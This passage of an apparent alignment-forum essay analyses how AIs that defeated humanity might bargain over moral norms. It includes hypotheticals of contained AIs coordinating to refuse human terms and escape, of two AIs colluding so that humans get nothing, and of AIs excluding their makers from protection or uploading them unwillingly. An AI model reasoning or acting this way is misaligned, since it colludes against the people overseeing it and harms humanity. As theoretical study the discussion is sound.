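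Reasoning from behind a veil can even turn AIs against humans. A later commenter on Soares's post imagined people who could keep any AI securely contained and would offer it one star for its cooperation. If it refused, they would shut it down and try another. Suppose they might create any of a thousand AIs, all equally likely. If all of them would accept the offer, each can expect only a thousandth of a star. But if they all refuse anything less than half the universe, and whichever one gets out divides its half among all their goals, each can expect a two-thousandth of a universe. They could coordinate on this even though most of them would never exist.

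### Which norms would victorious AIs want?

If Dai's suspicion is right, most of the bargaining is between AIs like the one that defeated us. Another reader of Critch's post expected the participants to be aggressive expanders, since they would have the most resources. This reader thought some might have distorted versions of human values, left over from failed attempts at alignment. Such AIs might care a little about people, or at least something similar.

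*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* tries to predict the moral verdicts of a population that could include AIs that had overthrown their makers, since those AIs would have survived and grown.

These AIs might want protection from stronger powers, but would also want to keep what they took from their makers. The table compares three norms they might consider.

| Norm | Protection for the AI | What the AI gives up | What a defeated humanity keeps |
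|---|---|---|---|
| Respect all boundaries and restore those already broken | Yes | The world it conquered, and perhaps what it built from it | The Earth and its self-government |
| Respect all boundaries as they now stand | Yes | Probably no more than a billionth | People's bodies and perhaps their homes |
| Respect the boundaries of anyone with bargaining power | Only if stronger powers think it has some | Nothing | Nothing |

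An AI confident of its importance would probably choose the narrowest norm, which protects only those with bargaining power. An AI less sure of its importance might prefer a norm that covers everyone, but it would still want the norm to start from the boundaries that existed after its victory.

The AIs might also agree never to invade one another but exclude the species that built them from that protection. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* described civilizations with a similarly limited norm, which condemn stealing only when the victim belongs to their own group.

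The AIs might hesitate if they planned to build AIs more capable than themselves, because they would then be in the position their own makers had been in. A rule against overthrowing one's creators would be useful to them, as long as it didn't apply to what they had already done. If it did apply to how they treated their surviving creators, it might stop them from killing the remaining humans, but it wouldn't return the Earth to human control.

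Bargaining among AIs can also leave humans with less than they could have got from one AI alone. The later commenter on Soares's post gives the example of people who refuse to release a paperclip-maximizing AI unless it gives them half of the universe. Meanwhile, a careless laboratory is about to release a staple-maximizing AI. The paperclip maximizer can refuse the humans' terms and let the staple maximizer take over, if the staple maximizer agrees to fill three quarters of the universe with paperclips and one quarter with staples. Both AIs get more than they would have if the paperclip maximizer had accepted the humans' offer, and the humans get nothing.

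In a population dominated by such AIs, a merged utility function could protect people better than a norm. Suppose the AIs hold 99% of the bargaining power, and the remaining 1% belongs to civilizations that would each give up a hundredth of a universe to save the people on Earth. If the members choose norms by something like a majority vote, the AIs can exclude humans from the norms' protection. In a merged utility function with weights that match those shares, the 1% would be far more than enough to save the Earth, because members who care that much need only about one ten-millionth of the total weight.

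The minority might also bargain for a better norm by supporting something the AIs wanted in return for a rule protecting defeated species. The AIs should accept if they value that support more than the billionth of a universe they would each give up. A norm negotiated this way would protect people for the same reason a merger would, which is that members with bargaining power cared about them.

### When do the predictions coincide?

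The more closely bargaining power determines the terms of the norm, the more the two predictions coincide. They can differ if civilizations choose a norm because it is obvious or simple, or if they choose it by a vote that ignores how strongly each member cares.

| How civilizations choose the norm | What the norm does for humanity | What a merged utility function does | Do they coincide? |
|---|---|---|---|
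| Powerful members trade over its terms | Protects people if members who care can secure their protection | Spares people if those members have enough weight | Largely |
| Parties with diminishing returns agree before knowing who they will be | Protects the losers | Gives the losers enough weight to survive | Yes, if human selves count enough |
| Parties with linear returns do the same | Has no insurance reason to protect the losers | Has no insurance reason to spare them | Yes |
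| Each civilization finds the same obvious norm by itself | Protects people if they meet its cut-off | Spares people only if members with weight care enough | Not necessarily |
| Bargainers adopt a simple rule without exceptions | Protects people while the rule lasts | Spares people only if members with weight care enough | Not necessarily |
| Victorious AIs outvote everyone else | May leave people out | Can spare people if a minority cares enough | Not necessarily |

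Even when people would survive under both the norm and a merged utility function, an AI following the merged function might upload them against their will. The norm would forbid this unless the bargainers had agreed on an exception.
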